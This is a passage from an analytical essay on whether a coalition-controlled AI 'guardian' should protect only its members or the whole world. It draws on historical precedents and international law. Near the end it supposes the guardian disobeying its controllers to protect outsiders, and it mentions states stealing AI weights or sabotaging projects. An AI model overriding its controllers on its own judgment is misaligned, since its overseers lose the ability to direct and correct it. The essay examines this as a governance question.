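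A guardian could also divert dangers other than invasion to excluded states. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 ransomware attacks a year, spread evenly over 100 countries, and 50 of those countries join a coalition whose guardian stops every attack on them. If the criminals redirect all the blocked attacks to outsiders, the number on each outsider doubles from 10 to 20 a year. If they redirect only half and give up on the rest, each outsider still suffers 15. Dangerous laboratories might also move to excluded states, since the guardian would probably watch members' own laboratories most closely. An excluded state could then face danger from a laboratory on its territory and become a target when the guardian acted to remove it.

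Protecting members could also make excluded states safer. A ransomware gang that lost its richest victims might go out of business, and if an epidemic never spread through member states, fewer infected travelers would carry it abroad. Excluded states would benefit without having to trust the coalition. But the guardian would have no duty to choose methods that helped them, or even to warn them of an attack headed their way.

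Excluded states on the coalition's borders might also become buffer zones. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every five years or so the generals found another region to guard because it protected the approaches to India, and that "those gateways are getting further and further away from India." A members-only guardian that watched neighboring countries for threats might then need to watch those countries' neighbors too.

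### Falling permanently behind

An excluded state might escape both attack and neglect and still gradually lose its independence. Aarne and Petrie explain that an early lead in AI can keep growing, because better AI speeds up research on the next generation of AI and on other technologies. Suppose the coalition's AI starts out twice as capable as an outsider's and doubles in capability every six months, while the outsider's doubles every year. After three years the coalition's AI will be 16 times as capable as the outsider's, even though the outsider's has improved eightfold.

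Such a state would have reason to act before the gap grew too wide, perhaps by using military strength that would soon be worth little. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will sabotage a rival's AI project if it seems about to give that rival dominance. Aarne and Petrie propose that leading states avoid this by offering one of two kinds of guarantee, with tamper-resistant chips helping to verify or enforce some of the terms.

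A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader keep advancing but promise that its AI won't threaten other states' independence. The leader might agree not to develop anything that would undermine those states' nuclear deterrents or deploy powerful new offensive weapons. The coalition could, for instance, train its guardian's drones to refuse offensive missions and let outsiders verify the training. Aarne and Petrie call this idea highly speculative and point out that even the word "defensive" is ambiguous, because a government may describe a strike on an enemy's missiles as defense. Checking for unforeseen weapons could require monitoring a country's whole research system.

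A balance-of-power guarantee would instead keep any state from getting too far ahead. States could limit the computing power used to train a model or the total computing power in their data centers, though better algorithms would gradually weaken such caps. They could agree to share their leading models. They could give each bloc the power to switch off much of the others' AI hardware, mainly so that a state that fell behind could bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology. The most thorough version would move all frontier development into one international project.

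Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer sovereignty guarantees, which let them keep most of the benefits of their lead. States that are behind may hold out for a balance of power. A guarantee that covers today's weapons may not cover those of ten years from now, and by then a state that relied on it would be too weak to negotiate a better one. Lagging states therefore have reason to bargain early, while their armies and economies still give them leverage.

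This is a serious problem for a members-only guardian, which has to be stronger than any dangerous rival AI it might need to suppress. A coalition with such a guardian could promise to respect outsiders' sovereignty, but it couldn't promise them a balance of power in AI. The most thorough guarantee of that balance would require moving the guardian into a joint project open to everyone. The excluded states would then gain a share of control, and the mandate would have to protect them too.

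China would lose most if an American-led coalition kept its lead. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing won't accept any agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place.

### Chinese reactions and the pressure to choose

Chinese scholars responded within days to Amodei's June 2026 proposal for a coalition of democracies. Yao Xu and Guo Borui, in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), noted that Amodei wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons only for domestic use. They reasoned that a ban meant to keep humanity safe would apply everywhere. Amodei's version would not limit American weapons aimed at other countries. He raised the ban in a discussion of civil liberties, where the concern is that a government might use such weapons against its own citizens. But people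 in China have reason to ask what would protect them from the same weapons, since a guardian that protects only coalition members would not.

Yao and Guo also think that the proposal serves Anthropic's commercial interests and its wish to repair relations with the Trump administration. They point out that the day after Amodei's essay appeared, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company couldn't easily separate users by nationality, it switched the models off for everyone.

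The order affected citizens of allied and rival countries alike. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that the European Union responded by stressing its digital sovereignty. If a coalition's leading member can cut off its allies so quickly, even members may share some of the outsiders' fear of dependence.

China has meanwhile been building its own organization. In July 2026, 29 governments signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. The following month, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race with China* (Martina, 2026) reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI cooperation in June. The letter told them that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and a competing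 initiative. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft read. It did not name China, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether it might still change. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that politicizing technology would "only stifle global AI advances".

Pax Silica concerns supply chains and promises no one military protection, so the letter is only a rough guide to how a coalition with a guardian would treat states that stayed on good terms with both sides. But it shows how a state could end up excluded without wanting to be. Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both groups, and RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* found in October that it still was. Both of its national supercomputers run on American chips, and the first opened late because the government was waiting for a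 US export license. Kazakhstan also buys technology from China and hopes to influence how AI is governed. "No country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence," its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told a conference in Shanghai.

Southeast Asian governments are also under pressure from both China and the United States. Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar quoted in NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026), thinks the pressure isn't new, but that the major powers are now much more willing to apply it in public. If a coalition's guardian protected only governments that sided with the coalition, a government that did so could lose its Chinese suppliers, while one that refused would face whatever dangers the guardian deflected from its members.

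## What would excluded states fear from a guardian that protects the whole world?

Under a global mandate, the guardian would protect even governments that refused to pick a side. Most countries can't get such protection elsewhere. They have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, and few could identify an engineered virus before their hospitals began to fill.

But the guardian would also have to stop dangers that excluded states themselves created. It could inspect such a state's laboratories, shut down its data centers and disable its weapons, and the state would have no vote in those decisions. The coalition might enforce the rules strictly against its rivals and overlook what its friends did. And if it sent the guardian to protect a country's people from their own rulers, the mission could grow into regime change.

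Governments raised similar objections to an American plan for controlling atomic energy in 1946, and to NATO's wars over Kosovo in 1999 and in Libya in 2011. Defenders of the plan and the wars had good answers to some of these objections.

### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan is the closest any government has come to proposing a guardian. In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and Bernard Baruch presented its offer to give them up to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity "potentially dangerous to world security" and inspect and license the rest. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, because it had to know more than anyone else to recognize cheating.

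Most of the plan came from a report that a State Department committee finished in March with help from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the report left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on adding it. States would face swift punishment for offenses such as possessing a bomb or interfering with the Authority, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," Baruch told the commission. He reasoned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

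The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after the controls were working. Baruch defended this order by saying that a country needs "more than words to reassure it" before it gives up a winning weapon. Washington was also sending its soldiers home quickly and saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet troops still in Europe.

The order of steps in the Baruch Plan was a serious problem for Moscow. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets while the United States had given up very little, and the Americans could then have abandoned the process with little loss. The paper calls this a "hidden U.S. veto". *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a June 2026 post about the plan's lessons for superintelligent AI, calls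 the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise". That is a little unfair, since Baruch offered to hand over control in stages and wanted the Authority's plants spread around the world so that no country would have them all if the agreement collapsed.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, violators would face punishment under their own country's laws, and the veto would remain. The plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone had tested the controls.

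Gromyko explained the deeper objection the following March, in a speech reported in the Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947). He said the control organ would have a majority whose goodwill the Soviet Union couldn't count on, and Moscow would not hand that majority "the fate of its national economy". The worry was reasonable, because most UN members were then closer to Washington than to Moscow. An excluded state would be in an even weaker position, since the Soviet Union would at least have had a vote.

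Smaller countries saw the plan differently. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands joined the United States, Britain, France and China in voting for it on December 30, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The six smaller countries had no veto to give up, and the plan would have let the UN punish a great power that built bombs illegally. But most of them were on good terms with Washington, so their votes are weak evidence of what a neutral state would have chosen. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and by early 1947 it had failed.

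Better terms probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, provided it came under the Security Council. But he had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Another Soviet diplomat privately told an aide to Baruch that Moscow wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Zaidi and Dafoe think that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail, and that by mid-1946 the Americans too were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

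They also think the veto that Baruch fought to abolish was probably worthless strategically. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction was the threat of war, and other countries could threaten war whatever the Security Council's rules were. A veto over a guardian would be worth much more, because if the guardian could disarm a great power without a war, only states that could veto its orders would be safe from it.

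### Kosovo

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, then part of Yugoslavia, and about nine in ten of its people were ethnic Albanians. In 1998 fighting between Albanian guerrillas and Serbian and Yugoslav forces drove more than 200,000 people from their homes. The Security Council called the situation a threat to peace in the region, but Russia and China opposed the use of force and could have vetoed a resolution authorizing it. After peace talks in France collapsed, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on March 24, 1999, without asking for the Council's approval.

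The bombing lasted 78 days. During that time Yugoslav and Serbian forces expelled about 850,000 Kosovo Albanians, and NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians, by Human Rights Watch's count. In June Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milošević, agreed to withdraw his forces, and most of the refugees went home within weeks.

British ministers said the war was lawful. In *Kosovo*, Littman quotes Foreign Secretary Robin Cook as claiming in February 1999 that Britain had clear legal authority "to prevent humanitarian catastrophe". Littman, a British barrister, was sure that it didn't, and reports that a House of Commons committee later found the war illegal but "moral". In 2000 an independent commission, set up on Sweden's initiative and led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone, gave the best-known version of this verdict, "illegal but legitimate". The commission considered the war illegal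 because the Security Council had not approved it, but legitimate because diplomacy had run out and the war had freed most of Kosovo's people from a long period of oppression.

NATO's defenders had a recent reason not to wait. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces had murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica, which the UN had declared a safe area. The defenders could also point out that the Security Council had recognized the danger in Kosovo. When Russia asked the Council to condemn the bombing, twelve members voted against and three in favor. Seven of the twelve were outside NATO. The vote did not authorize the war, but it suggests that NATO's critics were not speaking for all outsiders.

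Critics replied that the worst expulsions came after the bombing started. A UN tribunal later convicted senior Yugoslav and Serbian officials over those expulsions, so NATO was not mainly to blame. But its pilots could do little from high altitude to stop them. If a guardian had jammed the Yugoslav army's communications and immobilized its vehicles on the first night, far fewer people might have lost their homes.

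Excluded states would still ask who decides that an illegal operation is legitimate. Goldstone's commission had no stake in the war, but it reported more than a year after the fighting ended, so a finding that the bombing was illegitimate would have come too late to stop it. "Illegal but legitimate" is defensible as a judgment on one war, but as a standing instruction to a guardian, it would let the controllers ignore the law whenever they were convinced that their cause was good.

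Their convictions might also depend on who the culprit was. In the 1990s Turkey, a NATO member, emptied about 3,000 Kurdish villages and hamlets while fighting Kurdish rebels, and its allies didn't threaten to bomb it. Nor did anyone send an army to stop the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which killed at least half a million people. Defenders of the Kosovo war can fairly say that failing to rescue Rwandans was no reason to abandon Kosovo's Albanians. But a government without friends in the coalition would notice that the rules applied mainly to governments like itself.

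NATO's aims expanded less in Kosovo than they later did in Libya. Milošević stayed in office until October 2000, when mass protests forced him to accept his defeat in the previous month's election. The Security Council resolution that followed the bombing reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity, yet Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and the United States and most of its allies recognized it. Most Kosovo Albanians were delighted, but to Serbia it looked as if a war to protect civilians had taken away one of its provinces.

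### Libya and Syria

In Libya the intervening states did have the Security Council's authorization. After Muammar Gaddafi's forces attacked protesters in February 2011, a revolt spread across the country. The Council imposed sanctions, but by mid-March government troops were closing in on Benghazi, the largest city in rebel hands. The Arab League asked for a no-fly zone on March 12. On March 17 France's foreign minister, Alain Juppé, warned the Council that there might be only hours left. The Council then adopted Resolution 1973, which let states take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out any foreign occupation force.

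Ten members voted for the resolution and none against, while Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011) reports their reasons. Russia complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the resolution or what the limits were. India wanted to hear from the UN's envoy first. Brazil thought force might do "more harm than good" to the civilians it was meant to protect, and Germany expected heavy loss of life. China had similar doubts but didn't want to block what the Arab League and the African Union had requested.

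The resolution's supporters stressed that they only wanted to protect civilians. But Britain, Lebanon and Colombia also told the Council that Gaddafi's government had lost its legitimacy. Müllerson advises readers to notice when politicians start calling a government a "regime", since this may be the first step toward replacing it.

Air strikes began on March 19 and stopped the advance on Benghazi. In April Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they couldn't imagine a future for Libya with him in power. NATO kept bombing his forces as the rebels advanced, and Tripoli fell in August. On October 20 NATO aircraft hit the convoy Gaddafi was fleeing in, and rebels caught and killed him.

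NATO's defenders said that this was still protection, because civilians were under threat as long as Gaddafi's army was shelling cities such as Misrata, and he had announced ceasefires without keeping them. The American ambassador to NATO and the alliance's military commander called the operation a model intervention. A UN inquiry found that NATO had tried hard to avoid killing civilians, though the inquiry documented 60 such deaths. In 2016, however, a British parliamentary committee concluded that the British government had missed signs that the threat to civilians was overstated, and that a limited mission had drifted into "an opportunist policy of regime change". By then Libya was in its second civil war. Nobody can show how many people would have died in Benghazi without the air strikes, so the two sides are unlikely ever to agree on whether the war was worth it.

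Brazil tried to write better rules. In September 2011 President Dilma Rousseff told the UN General Assembly that people talked a lot about the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states should act when a government fails to shield its people from atrocities, but little about responsibility *in* protecting. GPPi's *Brazil as a Norm Entrepreneur* (2013) recounts that young diplomats then quickly drafted a paper on "responsibility while protecting", which Brazil presented to the Security Council that November. In it, Brazil asked states to use force only as a last resort, to stay within their mandate and to do no more harm than they had set out to prevent. It also asked the Council to monitor how states carried out its decisions.

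According to Igarapé Institute's *Implementing the Responsibility* (2013), Brazil was responding to what it saw as a disproportionate resolution and to allegations that NATO had used excessive force. It was not trying to abolish the responsibility to protect. Oxford Research Group's *Brazil and the Responsibility While Protecting Initiative* describes a concern that NATO's conduct might destroy the principle's credibility. Several Western governments worried that strict conditions would delay urgent rescues. Brazil hosted a debate on the idea at the UN in February 2012 but gradually stopped promoting it. Brazil's request for monitoring would be easier to meet with a guardian, which could log every order and action, but only if its controllers let outsiders read the logs.

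In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution on Syria, where Bashar al-Assad's government was killing protesters. The draft condemned the violence but didn't authorize force. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that it could not consider Syria apart from what had happened in Libya. Russia later vetoed more than a dozen other drafts on Syria. The UN estimates that Syria's civil war killed more than 300,000 civilians in its first ten years.

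Western diplomats suspected that Russia was using Libya as an excuse, and they may well be right. Assad was an old ally who bought Russian weapons and let the Russian navy use a Syrian port, so Moscow might have protected him anyway. But Brazil, India and South Africa had no such stake in Assad's survival and still abstained on the October draft. South Africa had voted for Resolution 1973 seven months earlier. Stretching the Libya mandate probably made the next one harder to obtain, and Syrians, who had nothing to do with Libya, suffered for it.

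A coalition with a guardian might not need anyone's consent to intervene a second time. In 2011, governments that felt deceived over Libya could at least withhold their votes on Syria, but excluded states would have no such vote.

### When the protection is worth the danger

An excluded state would have to weigh the extra protection it would get under a global mandate against any extra danger that the coalition would come to dominate it. A simple model makes this comparison explicit. Let *p* be the chance that a catastrophe would strike the state without a guardian, and *C* the resulting loss. A global guardian would remove a share *r* of that risk. A members-only guardian would remove a smaller share *s*, which is above zero because outsiders also benefit when it stops a pandemic that threatens members. Let *D* be the state's loss if the coalition came to dominate it, and let *g* and *m*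 be the chances of such domination under the global and members-only mandates.

The state's expected loss is *p*(1 − *r*)*C* + *gD* under the global mandate and *p*(1 − *s*)*C* + *mD* under the members-only mandate. The global mandate is better for it when

*p*(*r* − *s*)*C* > (*g* − *m*)*D*.

The left side is the value of the extra protection, and the right side is the harm from the extra risk of domination. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the formula.

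| | *p* | *r* | *s* | *C* | *D* | Value of extra protection | Most extra domination risk it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exposed small state** | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 100 | 60 | 5 | 8.3 percentage points |
| **Well-defended rival** | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 percentage points |

The small state faces a higher risk of catastrophe and has less independence to lose, perhaps because larger neighbors already tell it what to do. Its extra protection is worth 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, and dividing this by 60 gives the limit of 8.3 points. The rival has its own armed forces and laboratories, so it needs the guardian less and would lose more under foreign domination. If the global mandate added five points of domination risk, the small state would accept it and the rival would refuse. The vote on the Baruch Plan split roughly this way.

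The small state's answer could easily change. If it expected the guardian to do nothing whenever the aggressor was a friend of the coalition, *r* might be only 0.4, and the state's limit would fall from 8.3 points to 1.7, below the rival's. The limit would also fall to 1.7 if *s* were 0.7, which is plausible where the main danger is an engineered virus that even a members-only guardian would have to stop at its source.

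The model also treats a state as one person. For Gaddafi, foreign intervention meant losing power and then his life, while many people in Benghazi expected it to save their lives. A ruler deciding whether to accept a global guardian may set *D* very high and may not count the massacre of political opponents as a loss. So a government may object to being policed when its people don't, although they may come to agree with it if the intervention leaves them in a civil war.

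### Whether the mandate changes the danger

The guardian could do the same things under either mandate, so *g* and *m* may be nearly equal. If they were exactly equal, the right side of the formula would be zero, and every excluded state would do better under a global mandate that gave it any extra protection. MacAskill and Hadshar's argument about world government supports the view that *g* and *m* are close, since in their scenario the project can dominate everyone else because of its technological lead. Kosovo also supports it, since NATO fought a war there on behalf of people outside the alliance, even though its treaty promised protection only to members.

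But a mandate can also give the controllers new capabilities. The Americans would have learned from the Baruch Plan's survey where Soviet uranium and atomic plants were, and their bomber crews could have used the inspectors' maps. A global guardian might have a right to place sensors in every country's laboratories and map every government's networks. A members-only guardian could spy on some laboratories and networks in excluded states, but it would probably learn less, and those states could try to keep it out.

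If the guardian's developers trained it to refuse anything outside its mandate, the mandate would also affect which orders it obeyed. If a few members wanted to disarm an excluded state that threatened none of them, a members-only guardian should refuse. A global guardian might comply if they described the operation as preventing a future war. Human officials can object on similar grounds, and they can object more easily to a clear violation than to a generous interpretation. Even in Libya, the text of the mandate may have mattered a little. Resolution 1973 ruled out an occupation force, and no foreign army occupied the country, although the allies had their own reasons for keeping troops out.

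A global mandate could instead make domination less likely. A guardian that took seriously its duty to protect excluded states might refuse an order to attack or exploit them. In that case *g* would be lower than *m*, and even the well-defended rival should prefer the global mandate. This depends on whether the guardian would disobey its controllers to protect outsiders, which an excluded state would find very hard to check.

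MacAskill and Hadshar recommend giving countries outside the project large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. They warn that some may otherwise steal the AI's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), take shortcuts on safety in their own programs or attack the project's facilities. The rival in the example would be more capable of these acts than the small state, and it has a lower tolerance for domination. A coalition that raised the rival's fear by even three points could provoke one of the catastrophes its guardian was meant to prevent.

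In 1946 the Soviet Union had a safer alternative. It rejected the Baruch Plan and tested its own bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add much less strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, so a state that starts late can still become reasonably secure. They see no obvious point at which the same would be true of AI. An excluded state might also be prevented from building its own AI, because the guardian would have to stop dangerous rival AI under either mandate.

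## Can some states give a guardian authority over all states?

An excluded state might be safer with a global guardian and still deny that the coalition had any right to impose one on it. A right to stop a particular danger is also different from authority over others. A stranger who breaks a window to put out a fire may have done nothing wrong, but the homeowner doesn't have to obey them afterward. A guardian with a global mandate would need authority for much of its daily work, because it would expect governments to admit inspectors, register data centers and close laboratories when told to.

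### What a treaty can do to outsiders

The coalition would presumably set up its guardian by treaty. Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that hasn't joined it unless that state consents. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on a later convention that extends the rule to international organizations, calls this a fundamental principle, though lawyers debate its exceptions.

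The rule is much stricter about duties than about rights. A state outside the treaty takes on a duty only if it accepts in writing. If the parties mean to give it a right, they may presume that it agrees until it objects, and they can bind themselves not to withdraw the right without its consent. So a coalition could promise to protect Kenya, and bind itself to keep doing so, before Kenya's government replied, but it couldn't oblige Kenya to open any laboratory to inspectors unless Kenya accepted in writing.

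The coalition could offer to protect states that accept inspections, and let each government decide. It would have to be careful how it asked, because Article 52 voids a treaty obtained through an unlawful threat of force, and governments could easily take a request from the owners of a guardian as such a threat.

States don't need authority over other states to help the victim of an invasion. In its 1986 ruling on Nicaragua's complaint against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that states may use force to defend a country that declares itself the victim of an armed attack and asks for help. On those terms, a global guardian could lawfully resist the invasion of a state excluded from the coalition. Intervening against a dangerous laboratory or AI project is harder to justify legally, because nobody has attacked anyone and the host government refuses consent.

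Treaty rules can also become customary law, which binds states outside the treaty. This takes widespread practice by states that believe the law requires it, so a small coalition couldn't do it alone. Even then, a state that objects from the start is usually exempt from the new rule.

### Acting on everyone's behalf

In 1919 and 1945, governments claimed more power over outsiders than this rule seems to allow. Article 11 of the *Covenant of the League of Nations* (1919) made any war or threat of war "a matter of concern to the whole League", whether or not it affected a member. Under Article 17, the League would invite a non-member involved in a dispute to accept the duties of membership for that dispute. If the non-member refused and went to war against a member, it faced sanctions meant to stop its trade, even with other non-members. If two non-members were in a dispute and both refused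 the invitation, the League's Council could take measures to prevent them from fighting.

The League's court read these powers narrowly. In 1923 Finland wanted a ruling on whether Soviet Russia had broken its promises about Eastern Karelia, a region on their border. Russia, which was not a member, refused to take part, and the court declined to give an opinion because the League's methods of settling disputes could apply to a non-member only with its consent. Sanctions against a non-member that attacked a member didn't require consent, but they amounted to ordinary collective defense. Even these sanctions were weak in practice. In 1938 Japan, which had left the League and was at war with China, rejected an Article 17 invitation, and the Council let each member decide whether to impose sanctions.

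Article 2(6) of the United Nations Charter makes the UN responsible for ensuring that non-members follow its principles. The jurist Hans Kelsen nevertheless thought the article was meant to bind non-members too, and recognized that this would break with the older law. The Security Council has been more cautious. When it ordered members to impose sanctions on Rhodesia's white-minority government in the 1960s, it only urged non-members to do the same. Switzerland, then outside the UN, replied that it wasn't bound but would limit its trade with Rhodesia voluntarily.

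The argument over Article 2(6) matters less today because almost every state has joined the UN. Nearly any state that a coalition excluded would have agreed, in Articles 24 and 25, that the Security Council acts on its behalf and that it will carry out the Council's decisions. But that consent applies to the Council, and a coalition can't acquire it by building a guardian more effective than the Council. Under Article 103, the Charter also prevails over any other treaty its members sign, so its general ban on force would override a coalition agreement to use force abroad without the Council's approval.

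Article 106 comes closest to letting a few states act for everyone. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, China and France were to consult on "joint action on behalf of the Organization" until the Council had enough troops under Article 43 to begin its work. No state ever concluded an Article 43 agreement, so this transitional arrangement has arguably never ended, though the five have never taken joint action under it. It wouldn't help a guardian coalition much, because all UN members accepted it when they ratified the Charter, and it covers only those five powers acting together. Only two of them, the United States and Britain, are among the nine founders in Forethought's plan.

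The boldest precedent is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). In September 1948 Jewish militants in Jerusalem murdered Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, and the General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could claim compensation from the government responsible. Israel was not yet a member. The Court held that fifty states, "representing the vast majority of the members of the international community", had been able to create a body with "objective international personality", so a non-member couldn't escape a claim by refusing to recognize the UN.

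The court also held that the UN has powers its Charter doesn't mention, if they are essential to its duties. An advocate of a global guardian could use this holding to claim many powers for it, since it would be charged with preventing every catastrophe. But against outsiders, the UN gained only the capacity to bring claims. The court assumed that the state in question had already broken an obligation, and it didn't allow the UN to invent new ones. In a summary of the opinion, the court describes the UN as "certainly not a super-state". A coalition of nine would also be far from a vast majority, with less than 5 percent of the UN's present membership.

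If the coalition counted as a regional body, the Security Council could use it for enforcement, but the coalition would need the Council's authorization under Article 53. NATO's critics cited this rule over Kosovo. Article 54 would also require the coalition to keep the Council fully informed, even about planned operations. A coalition stretching from Canada to New Zealand might not count as regional, but the ban on force would still apply to it. Brookings (2007) lists only two exceptions to that ban: self-defense and action the Council authorizes.

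The Council does sometimes approve an intervention afterward. In August 1990 West African states sent troops into Liberia's civil war without the Council's authorization, and the following January it commended their efforts. A coalition couldn't count on similar leniency, especially if it had acted against a friend of a permanent member.

### When the UN authorizes and a few states command

The Security Council can lend its authority to a few states, because Article 48 lets it choose whether all members or only some will carry out a decision. A coalition that persuaded the Council to authorize its guardian would have the strongest legal basis available, but the wars in Korea and the Gulf suggest that the Council might keep little control over it.

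When North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950, neither was a UN member. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council over which government should hold China's seat, so it wasn't there to cast a veto. On June 27, in Resolution 83, the Council recommended that members help South Korea repel the attack. On July 7 the UN Security Council (1950) passed Resolution 84 by seven votes to none, with Egypt, India and Yugoslavia abstaining. It recommended that contributing states put their forces under a unified command led by the United States, asked Washington to name the commander, and let the command fly the UN flag. It also requested reports "as appropriate". Later that month the Council made the same command responsible for determining what relief Korean civilians needed, and again requested reports.

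The Council had set no end date and kept no power to replace the commander. After the Soviet Union returned in August, it could veto any new instructions. In early October India passed on a Chinese warning that China would enter the war if American troops crossed into the North. The General Assembly, where nobody has a veto, nevertheless endorsed steps to ensure stability "throughout Korea". American troops crossed, and China was fighting them within weeks. The American president, Harry Truman, didn't need the Council's permission to dismiss the commander, Douglas MacArthur, in April 1951. The command still exists. In 1994 the UN's secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, told North Korea that dissolving it was a matter for the American government and not for any part of the UN.

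The Council was more specific in the Gulf. Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, and in November the Council passed Resolution 678, which gave Iraq until January 15, 1991, to leave and meet the Council's other demands. After that, states cooperating with Kuwait could use "all necessary means" to enforce those demands and restore peace in the area, and they were to keep the Council regularly informed. But this resolution had no end date either. To withdraw its permission, the Council would have needed a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto. The American lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto". More than twelve years later, in 2003, the United States and Britain cited Resolution 678 in their legal case for invading Iraq.

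The Council has since put time limits on many authorizations, so that a veto ends the permission instead of prolonging it, but it still can't recall an army that somebody else commands. It had some informal leverage in 1990 because its approval brought partners and money. Robert Keohane and the philosopher Allen Buchanan note in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) that other countries paid about 80 percent of the costs of the 1991 war. When the United States invaded Iraq without the Council's authorization, it had to pay more than 80 percent itself, at least in the war's first months. A coalition with a guardian would have less need of partners and their money, so it would lose less by acting without the Council.

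### Rescuing people who never agreed

The law may be a poor guide to what is right in an emergency it wasn't written for. Suppose an excluded state has refused to recognize the guardian, and a virus is about to escape from one of its laboratories. The guardian remotely seals the building's ventilation and destroys the samples. This hurts nobody and prevents a pandemic that would have killed millions, many of them in that country. Most people would be glad, but it is less clear that the coalition had a right to intervene, or that the state owes the coalition any obedience afterward.

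Early writers on international law did not always insist on consent. Tsagourias and White recount in *Collective Security* that in the seventeenth century Hugo Grotius held that states could punish grave crimes that had not injured them, since kings had "the Care of human society in general". A century later Emer de Vattel held that the right to prevent a danger grows with the danger's probability and severity, which is close to the Bush administration's reasoning in 2002. Either might have let the coalition destroy the virus. But Grotius left each state to judge when to act, so on his view the excluded state would have an equal right to raid a dangerous laboratory in a coalition country.

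Immanuel Kant wanted a federation for peace that would grow as more states joined but could not compel them. Anyone who takes consent that seriously would probably say that the guardian wronged the state, if only slightly, and that the coalition owes it an explanation and the cost of repairs. The coalition could answer that the state would have agreed if it had understood the danger. That is probably true of this one virus, but it doesn't mean the state would have agreed to give a foreign AI permanent access to its laboratories.

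A common view among democratic theorists is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a vote. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle includes far more people than its supporters expect. Whom a decision affects depends on which options are on the agenda, so the only safe course is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everybody in the world. By this standard, nine governments are the wrong electorate for a guardian. But the principle also counts against the excluded state, whose laboratory endangered billions of people who had no say in its safety rules.

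In 2008, the political theorist Arash Abizadeh relied on a narrower principle, that a government owes a democratic justification to everyone it coerces, including the foreigners its border guards threaten with force. Under this principle, people abroad who might have caught the virus don't get a vote on how the laboratory is run, because the laboratory wasn't coercing them. The laboratory's staff and government do have a claim against the coalition, because it overrode their decisions. A guardian that can disable any laboratory is a standing threat to every country that has one, so most of the world could make the same claim before the guardian acts.

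The political theorist David Miller replied to Abizadeh that stopping people from doing one particular thing, while leaving them plenty of other options, is prevention, not coercion. That would be a good defense of a guardian that only stopped runaway viruses, but a much weaker one if the guardian told governments how to run their research, networks and armies.

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree whenever someone else could interfere with them at will, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By this standard, a state excluded from the coalition is unfree even if the guardian always rescues it, because nothing the state controls prevents the coalition from using the guardian differently. Pettit doesn't count interference as domination if the people subject to it control it. A state that had once consented to the guardian but could no longer influence or leave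 it would therefore still be dominated.

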